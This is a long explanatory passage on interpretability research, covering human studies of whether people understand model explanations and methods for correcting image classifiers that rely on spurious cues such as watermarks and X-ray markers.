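Some of the synonyms worked without making sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A label can therefore control a model reliably even if it means nothing to a human reader, so testing its effect on the model cannot replace testing whether people understand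 it.

People had chosen nearly all of these concepts in advance and could already name them. The one closest to a machine concept was "more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer". Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained a new word for the concept, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The word conveyed the concept from one model to another, but nobody tested whether people could learn it.

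### Whether people could understand every machine concept

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they succeed on new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it holds, no concept that such a network learns would be permanently beyond human understanding, given the right explanation.

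Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single ideal explanation of a network's behaviour to aim for. They begin with the premise that the world contains regularities that let us describe many observations briefly. The motion of a pendulum, for example, reduces to an equation and a starting position. Training data inherit such regularities, and a network can generalise only by capturing some of them. Its internal structure therefore contains an explanation of its own behaviour. A person's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

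None of this implies that people can understand the explanation. The researchers conjecture that people can, and argue that efforts to understand networks from the inside cannot succeed otherwise.

A short explanation can still be hard to understand, as they acknowledge with the example of a compressed computer file, which is shorter than the original but harder to read. A faithful explanation can be unintelligible too. A printout of all the weights, with instructions for multiplying them, would match the network at every layer but wouldn't help a reader understand it. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of crude rules, in which case there may be no neat algorithm to find. Sutter and colleagues showed that many procedures fit the same network unless researchers restrict the mapping, which is a further problem for the idea of a single ideal explanation.

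In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage application because of a network's credit score. She points to a neuron with the output 13,483 and asks what fact about her that number represents. The bank replies that the number means nothing on its own. Cappelen and Dever propose that what a network's states mean depends partly on things outside it, such as the history that connects them with real borrowers. If so, even a complete account of the computation would not determine which concept a unit represents.

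The AlphaZero study offers limited support for optimism by showing that the best human players can probably learn some machine concepts. However, its filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so it provides no evidence about the rest. The optimistic conjecture is also hard to refute, because when people fail to understand a feature, defenders of the conjecture can always say that nobody has found the right explanation yet. Longo and colleagues' opposite conjecture, that some machine concepts will prove impossible to convey, is equally hard to confirm.

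### Why a discovery needs an experiment in the world

If the unnamed unit in the X-ray network passes every other test, researchers may suspect that it detects an unknown sign of pneumonia. More experiments on the network can't confirm this. Switching the unit off can show that the prediction depends on it, and editing the X-ray can show which pattern activates it, but the image contains only what the X-ray machine recorded. To learn whether the pattern corresponds to anything in the lung, researchers have to examine the patient in another way.

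Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, build this requirement into their definition of an explanation. A first experiment on a tissue sample produces data, such as a microscope image. The network classifies the image and provides a heatmap. An explanation is a hypothesis that links the heatmap to the sample, such as "the highlighted areas contain tumour", and predicts the result of a second experiment on the same sample. The heatmap alone does not qualify. To test the hypothesis, researchers could stain the tissue for the products of known cancer genes, or cut out the highlighted areas with a laser and look for cancer mutations. If they find none, the hypothesis is wrong, which casts doubt on both the heatmap and the network.

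Experiments on the sample test whether a highlighted area contains a real sign of disease, while experiments on the model test whether the network uses that area. Staining might confirm that the area contains tumour even though the network based its answer on the tissue next to it. Erasing the area from the image might show that the network relies on it, even though it contains only a fold in the tissue. Researchers can claim that a network has discovered a sign of disease only if the sign is real and the network uses it.

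A clinical trial of the whole system shows whether using the network helps patients but not why, so it is no substitute for an explanation. Boge and Mosig compare this with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, James Lind's trial gave good evidence that lemons cure the disease, but the remedy remained in dispute for more than a century. Juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, limes worked less well than lemons, and nobody could explain why until vitamin C was discovered. A network that predicts well for unknown reasons could fail just as unexpectedly at another hospital.

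The most direct experiment would be to change the supposed cause in a patient and see whether the disease changes, but this is usually impossible or unethical. Examining an existing sample by a second method is much easier, but Boge and Mosig found that researchers had rarely done so. In the pathology studies they reviewed, many explanations were testable in principle, but nobody had tested them systematically.

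## Testing whether people understand the explanation

An explanation that passes every other test is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. For example, the heatmaps of the aeroplane pictures were accurate, but researchers still overlooked the borders that the network relied on.

Researchers measure at least five things when they test understanding. The table illustrates each with the X-ray network that relies on a marker from portable machines.

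| What people do | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Say that they understand | "I understood the explanation" | They are satisfied with the explanation |
| Name a feature | Write "marker from a portable machine" | They have the right concept for it |
| Predict where a feature is active | Click on the marker in a new X-ray | They can recognise the feature in new cases |
| Predict the model's output | Expect the answer "pneumonia" because of the marker | They can anticipate the model on similar inputs |
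| Catch the model's errors | Reject "pneumonia" for a healthy patient | They can decide when to rely on the model |

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. A radiologist may reject wrong diagnoses because she reads X-rays well, without understanding anything about the network. She may also predict most of its answers by diagnosing the patients herself, since the network is usually right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore separately counts how often participants choose the model's predicted class and how often they choose the true class. A study also needs a comparison group that sees no explanation.

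*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways of testing whether people can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and predict what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is the better test of whether someone knows what the answer depends on. For example, it can ask whether the network would still answer "pneumonia" without the marker.

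### What a questionnaire can establish

The System Causability Scale of Holzinger and colleagues measures what users say about an explanation. They rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. To illustrate the scale, a physician in Ottawa rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, cholesterol and smoking:

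| Statement, shortened | Rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all known relevant causes in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I know | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
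| Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references | 4 |
| I received the explanations in a timely and efficient way | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, which gives a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, from a user who strongly disagrees with every statement, so 0.86 is less impressive than it seems. Holzinger and colleagues also caution that the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5, which makes sums and averages hard to interpret.

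One physician's report can show whether that physician found the explanations acceptable and where they fell short. The individual ratings are more useful than the total because they show that the physician had doubts about the data and about using the explanations with existing knowledge. The report cannot show that other physicians would agree, or that this one could predict the tool's output or notice its mistakes. It also provides little evidence about neural networks, because the Framingham tool is a conventional risk model with a short list of inputs.

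### Predicting a model without knowing its rule

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared what people say with what they can do. They showed 200 people curves that fluctuated randomly, each with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each curve. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the rule exactly. A heatmap marked where the added part was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

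Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps so that they only partly overlapped the right place.

| Overlap | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
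| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70%. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications. Of these 23, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words. Naming the right rule was a better sign of predicting well than the reverse, since 12 of the 14 people who named it also predicted well.

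Self-reports were much less informative. With fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43), and with less accurate heatmaps most correlations were close to zero. In real use, people usually can't tell how accurate an explanation is, so they also can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

### A test that people could pass by elimination

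In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw examples of images that activate a unit in an image network most and least, and then chose which of two new images activates it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, and close to chance (50%) without any examples. Experts did no better than lay people.

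*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the test to compare nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for all nine, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The two new pictures came from the extremes of the unit's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. Accuracy dropped sharply when slightly less extreme pictures were used for two of the networks. Participants could therefore recognise a unit's strongest examples without understanding its ordinary behaviour.

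Participants can also answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the pictures that activate it least show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures, they can choose the other one.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They kept the least activating pictures but replaced the most activating ones with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The 2020 study's comparison without examples could not have shown this, because it also removed the pictures that make elimination possible.

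The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 gains 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 gains about 26. But as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the gains are 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is therefore strong evidence that the raw scores are not comparable, but it gives only weak support for the claim that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

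### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating options. They compared six vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text.

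The units were sparse autoencoder features from each model's last layer. To make the comparison fair, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 pictures for every model and, for each picture, selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. They analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and nine heatmaps showing where it is active. In the click task, they then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the share $p$ of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on the share $p_\mu$ with a value below the average:

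$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 80% of the pixels have below-average values and a participant clicks on one whose value is higher than that of 95% of all pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks in this example would average only 0.35.

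In the description task, participants wrote what they thought the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP scored how well each description matched the photographs that activated the feature most strongly, with chance at about 0.19. Colin and colleagues call this score plausibility, although it measures fit with the photographs, not with what people expect. A separate language model measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

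| Model | Click score (out of 100) | Match with photographs | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

On both tasks, all four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The clicks were compared with the output of an attribution method. With a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The descriptions were scored by CLIP, which was also one of the models under test. ViT-B also scored higher than the four foundation models with each of six other models as the judge, and SigLIP came last even when it was the judge.

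People's confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions (0.34 for the match with photographs and 0.30 for agreement). DINOv2 is the clearest case, as people were most confident about its features but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. Confidence was more informative in *Keeping Parts Honest*, where participants averaged 2.95 on a four-point confidence scale when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

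More capable models were not easier to understand. The click score did not correlate significantly with accuracy at classifying pictures (−0.48), dividing them into regions (−0.54) or grouping the parts of an object (0.12). With only six models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off. It therefore cannot establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is largely independent of capability.

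Two properties did correlate with the scores. The first was how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the picture, with correlations of 0.91 for the click score, 0.99 for the match with photographs and 0.82 for agreement. The scoring formula probably doesn't explain these correlations, because it gives random clicks lower scores when the activation is concentrated. The second was how well the model's broad similarities between objects match people's, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset and lower, non-significant correlations on another. The two properties may also occur together in these six models, so it is unclear whether either makes features easier to understand.

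The results support claims about naming features and recognising them in new pictures. Participants never had to predict a model's answer, so the results don't show that understanding ViT-B's features would help anyone predict its mistakes.

### When heatmaps help people predict a model

An earlier study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), directly tested whether 1,150 participants could predict a model's answers. They saw pictures with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers on new pictures without heatmaps, so that a heatmap couldn't give away the answer. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw uninformative ones that marked eye-catching areas without using the model.

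In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the last, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over three rounds:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
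| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity maps over noisy copies of the picture, helped significantly with the dogs and the leaves. Grad-CAM helped most with the dogs, although it had done badly at picking out the right object in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. A coarse map is enough to show that a model relies on the snow rather than the animal. None of the six methods in the study helped with the foxes.

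Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help. Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the marked areas look alike in both classes, and the methods were indeed less useful when these areas were more similar. If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, a reader doesn't know whether the model relies on their shape, size or colour. Explanations that also identify the concept might help, as Concept Relevance Propagation did when people had to judge the influence of a black border.

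Experiments like these are expensive, so some researchers replace the human participants with models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's behavior from its explanations, and uses the result to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations. In that case, a high score may show only that one model is good at predicting another.

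### Catching a model's mistakes

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that predicting a model's answer and judging whether that answer is right are different skills. It also cites several studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI, whether or not the AI was right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people to check a model's written reasoning, some of which contained errors. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound. People detected fewer errors when they trusted and agreed with the model more, so a high trust rating is not evidence that someone has checked the explanation.

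Concepts can help people resist a model's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. In two experiments with 705 people, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked participants to identify fraudulent emails or to distinguish two species of sparrow. The model was right about eight of the ten items that each person saw. These are the percentages that participants got right:

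| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Its answer and concepts that users could change | 83 | 83 |

Overall, people did little better with the model's concepts and answer than with its answer alone, and those with the most help were only three points more accurate than the model by itself. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the other email group, which could also change the concepts, did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. For the sparrows, people did significantly better with help than without it only when the model was right.

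About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but made no difference for the emails. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the exclusion helped in only one experiment. They suggest that concepts are most useful when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to check; a striped chest is easier to check than an "operational tone" in an email.

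People used the concepts sensibly when they used them at all. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Because they left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged, simulations in which an expert corrects every error, such as those of Koh and colleagues, overestimate the benefit for ordinary users.

### How many concepts people will use

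Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people. The best evidence for such a limit comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in a picture, and an explanation then combined the marked concepts into a score for each of four possible answers. The fourth group saw only example pictures for each answer.

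| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of those present. People predicted the model's answers only slightly better with concepts than with example pictures, and this difference is uncertain because individual results varied widely. For the concept groups, the last column shows the answer that followed from the concepts people marked. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore led directly to wrong predictions, although the explanation would have given the model's answer if people had marked every concept correctly.

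Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, knowing that longer explanations matched the model more often. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. This is a rule of thumb for lay people who have to check every concept, but developers looking for a fault may accept more. Some later work uses more, such as *Clarity* (2026), which showed people up to 70 concepts at a time and had them judge from the concepts alone whether a model was right.

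The limit applies only to what a person has to read, so the model's whole vocabulary can exceed it. Steerling, for example, could show only the ten concepts that contributed most to a prediction. But if those ten account for only 40% of the score, a reader who understands all of them still doesn't know where most of the prediction came from. A short explanation should therefore state what share of the score it leaves out.

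## Correcting the model when its reasons contradict human knowledge

People who understand an explanation may still disagree with it. If the explanation has passed the earlier tests, a reviewer has to decide whether the model is wrong, the experts are wrong, or the concept has the wrong label.

The label is usually the easiest to check. Suppose a unit labeled "bone spur" lowers the model's arthritis grade, and doctors object that spurs should not do this. The unit may actually respond to overexposed edges, which can be tested with X-rays that have such edges but no spurs. The model is probably wrong if adding or removing the suspicious cue changes its predictions and its accuracy falls on data where the cue is no longer correlated with the answer. The experts may be wrong if the feature still predicts the answer at other hospitals and a second method of examination finds a physical basis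 for it.

A model's reasons can contradict expert knowledge and still reflect a real pattern in the data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients by predicting who would return to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowers this risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the data, patients with asthma did return less often, because they had received better care from the start. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but acting on it would have denied these patients the care that had protected them. To expose the problem, a reviewer would have to compare patients with and without asthma who received the same care.

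An input that experts consider irrelevant may also be a suppressor. In the earlier example, the model subtracts $x_2 = d$ from $x_1 = z + d$ to recover the target $z$. If a reviewer forbids $x_2$, and $z$ and $d$ have equal variance, the best remaining linear estimate of $z$ is $x_1/2$, with an average squared error of half the variance of $z$. It is therefore worth finding out how the model uses an input before forbidding it.

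### Adding counterexamples

If the model is at fault, developers can correct it only after someone has noticed the cue it wrongly relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes corrections to the dataset, to the model and at the time of use.

The simplest correction to the data is to add counterexamples, such as horses without a copyright tag and cars with one. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with networks that a meaningless marker had misled about automobiles. The researchers added the marker to 9,000 pictures of other things and measured how often the prediction changed:

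$$S = \Pr\big[f(x, \text{patch}) \neq f(x, \text{clean})\big]$$

The misled networks changed 33.5% of their predictions, compared with 1.2% for networks trained on clean data. Further training on counterexamples reduced this to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. The shortcut's effect was still about eight times as large as in the clean networks.

### Penalising attribution to forbidden regions

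Developers can also keep the data and change what training rewards. In the method of Ross and colleagues, annotators supply a mask in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

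Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to forbidden inputs, and the last keeps the weights small.

Suppose a two-class model computes its score as a weighted sum of its inputs, gives one class a probability of 0.9, and has a weight of 2 on a forbidden pixel. The derivative in the second term is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2 = −1.6, so the pixel adds (−1.6)² = 2.56 to that term's sum. With a weight of 0.5 and the same probability, it would add 0.16.

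Ross and colleagues chose to reduce the model's sensitivity to forbidden inputs because nobody knows in advance how sensitive it should be to the right ones. They penalized this sensitivity instead of deleting the forbidden inputs because the human masks marking them can be imprecise.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training pictures the square's brightness depended on the digit $y$ ($255 - 25y$), while in the test pictures it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty, its test accuracy returned to 96%, the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

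Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, if those data contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. If nobody knows what to forbid, they suggest training a model, forbidding the inputs it is most sensitive to, training another, and so on. An expert can then choose among accurate models that rely on different evidence. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy.

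### When the explanation improves and the behaviour does not

A network can reduce this penalty while still relying on the cue. Suppose its answer switches to "horse" when a tag's brightness exceeds 0.5, and the brightness is always 0 or 1. Changing the brightness slightly from either value doesn't affect the answer, so the sensitivity and the penalty are zero, even though erasing the tag still changes the answer.

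*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared six correction methods and measured, with three attribution methods, how much relevance remained on the cue. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Pictures and correction | Test accuracy | Relevance on cue: input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits, penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
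| Clothing, none | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Clothing, reward for relevance in the right place | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Skin, none | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin, penalty on Grad-CAM | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

On the digit images, the penalty restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without the squares, but only the attribution method used in the penalty assigned no relevance to the squares afterward. On the clothing images, two of the three methods indicated less reliance on the squares after the correction, but accuracy stayed about 31 points below that of a network trained without them.

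The skin pictures are harder to judge. According to Grad-CAM, relevance on the coloured patches in some of them almost disappeared, while accuracy stayed the same. The patches were in the original photographs, so there was no version without them for comparison. The network may have stopped using the patches without any effect on its accuracy, or it may still have used them.

Penalising one wrong reason can also leave another in place. After researchers penalised the model for relying on the patches, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some skin pictures, a possible cue they had not known about.

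The same comparison included a control in which the masks marked arbitrary places. One method raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points with these masks and by 18.2 points with correct ones. Its gains are therefore weak evidence that it used the human feedback.

### Letting a person correct explanations during training

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, involve a person while the model is still learning. Their procedure repeats these steps:

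1. Train the model on the examples labelled so far.
2. Select an unlabelled example that should be informative.
3. Show a person the example, the model's answer and an explanation of it.
4. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
5. Make copies of the example in which the marked part is random or comes from another example, keep the same answer, and add them to the training data.

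The person's marks become counterexamples. Ordinary interactive training collects only answers, so it would not reveal when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. On test pictures with squares of random shade, accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample per training picture. With more counterexamples, it exceeded the 85% they measured for the gradient penalty. A program supplied complete and correct feedback for every training picture, so accuracy would probably be lower with feedback from real users.

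In another test, two rules gave the same answer for every picture, so no number of labelled answers could have taught the model which one to use. Corrections to its reasons moved a classifier biased towards using few features closer to the intended rule, but had little effect on a classifier without this bias. Feedback about reasons can therefore teach a model the intended rule when labels cannot distinguish it from another, provided that the model is suited to learning that rule.

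People also have to notice when an explanation is wrong. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of answers from a supposed AI system with different explanations. Six believed it had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, eleven when the explanations became correct, and two when the explanations stayed wrong. The task used nine-pixel pictures, so noticing the error was much easier than on an X-ray.

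Counterexamples can require a lot of this human work. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports that, in the comparison of six methods, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen annotated pictures to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

### Removing a unit or direction

If retraining is too expensive, developers can set a unit to zero or subtract a direction from the activations while the model runs. Either edit can damage other concepts that use the same unit or an overlapping direction. Suppose "horse" lies along (1, 0) and "tag" along (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a horse without a tag has the activations (1, 0). Subtracting the part along the tag direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the horse reading falls from 1 to 0.64 even though the photograph has no tag.

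The same risk exists in real networks. Achtibat and colleagues describe a watermark filter that also responded to a puma's whiskers. They measured how switching off such filters affected individual predictions, but this can't show whether it would make a classifier more accurate on pictures without watermarks. To test this, developers need to compare accuracy on those pictures before and after switching off the filters.

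Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which sparse autoencoder features were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. These features may therefore not be the best units to remove, even though many have labels.

### Removing the cue from the input

DictXAI, which describes a picture as a sum of dictionary items, can be used to delete a cue before the network receives it. Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a watermark to every training picture of a 6. In separate experiments, the watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature in the corner.

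They trained a dictionary of 400 items on the marked pictures and used it to explain the misled networks' predictions. They ranked the items by how much of their relevance fell inside an exact outline of the mark, which stood in for a person's judgment. They then subtracted the highest-ranked items from the pictures and retrained the networks.

The mark appeared on 20% of the test pictures, regardless of digit. Accuracy differed from that of a reference network trained on unmarked pictures by at most 0.7 percentage points with the stripe, 0.0 with the dotted line and 0.2 with the signature. About 18% of the test pictures were marked digits other than 6, so a network that classified every marked picture as a 6 would have lost up to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

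Schnake and colleagues had to remove only 1.0% to 5.8% of the items to get the best results. Deleting individual pixels by their relevance meant removing 5.7% to 9.6% of them and left grey areas with sharp edges. Methods based on square patches, frequencies or wavelets did not improve on the misled network for the stripe or the dotted line.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers tried many amounts of removal and reported the highest accuracy on the test pictures. A real user would also lack a perfect outline of the mark. The paper's main text describes training new networks from scratch, whereas its supplement describes further training of the misled ones on cleaned pictures from the test split. If the supplement is correct, training may have included the same digits as the final test. The absolute accuracies would then be too high, but the comparison with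 the reference would still be fair because the reference had the same advantage.

### Whether the network can recover the cue

Schnake and colleagues argue that removing a cue from the training data prevents the network from relying on it again by another internal route, because the network can't learn to use a cue from images that contain no trace of it. If developers only switch off the unit that detects the cue, further training can build another detector for it. The cleaned data would also protect any model later trained on it.

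The argument is sound if the removal is complete, but the cleaned digits still had a faint trace of the mark, and even a small remainder can matter. In the six-method comparison, accuracy on the digits rose by 6.7 points instead of 20 when the counterexamples removed only part of the grey square. Removal can also create a new cue if it leaves a visible blemish mainly on pictures of one class.

A deleted cue may also survive in other inputs. If developers deleted "asthma" from the pneumonia records, a model could infer it from an inhaler prescription and learn the same dangerous rule. Asthma should also raise a patient's estimated risk, so deleting it would remove information that a good model needs. The actual fault would remain in the data, because the recorded outcomes would still depend on earlier care.

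The cue and the evidence can also overlap within a picture. Suppose someone had drawn a stripe along the top bar of every 7, and DictXAI described the bar and the stripe with a single stroke of strength 5. The digit contributed 3 of that strength and the stripe contributed 2. Subtracting the stroke would erase the bar as well as the stripe and leave something like a 1. The experiment was easier because the dictionary could largely separate the marks from the digits.

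The marker from portable X-ray machines combines these difficulties. Developers can crop it out, but pictures of patients lying in bed may still look different from those of patients standing up. A patient's inability to stand is useful evidence of how ill they are, but not of what their lungs look like. Whether the network should use this evidence depends on what the hospital wants to know. For cues like this, collecting pictures of healthy and sick patients from both kinds of machine is safer than deleting everything associated with one kind.

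### Training toward human similarity judgments

Each of these methods targets a particular cue. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead change how a network organises pictures in general. One network they studied placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, probably because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

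Collecting enough human judgments to retrain a large network would be expensive, so they start with a small set and extend it with a second network, the teacher:

1. Fit a transformation of the teacher's activations to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, including how uncertain people were.
2. Group a large collection of photographs by their similarity in the transformed space.
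3. Draw two photographs from one group and one from another, and have the teacher give each pair a probability of being the most similar.
4. Train the network under correction, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values.

If the teacher's probability for a pair is $p$ and the student's is $q$, the loss for three photographs is

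$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

For example, if the teacher outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the loss is about 0.18. It is zero when their outputs are identical.

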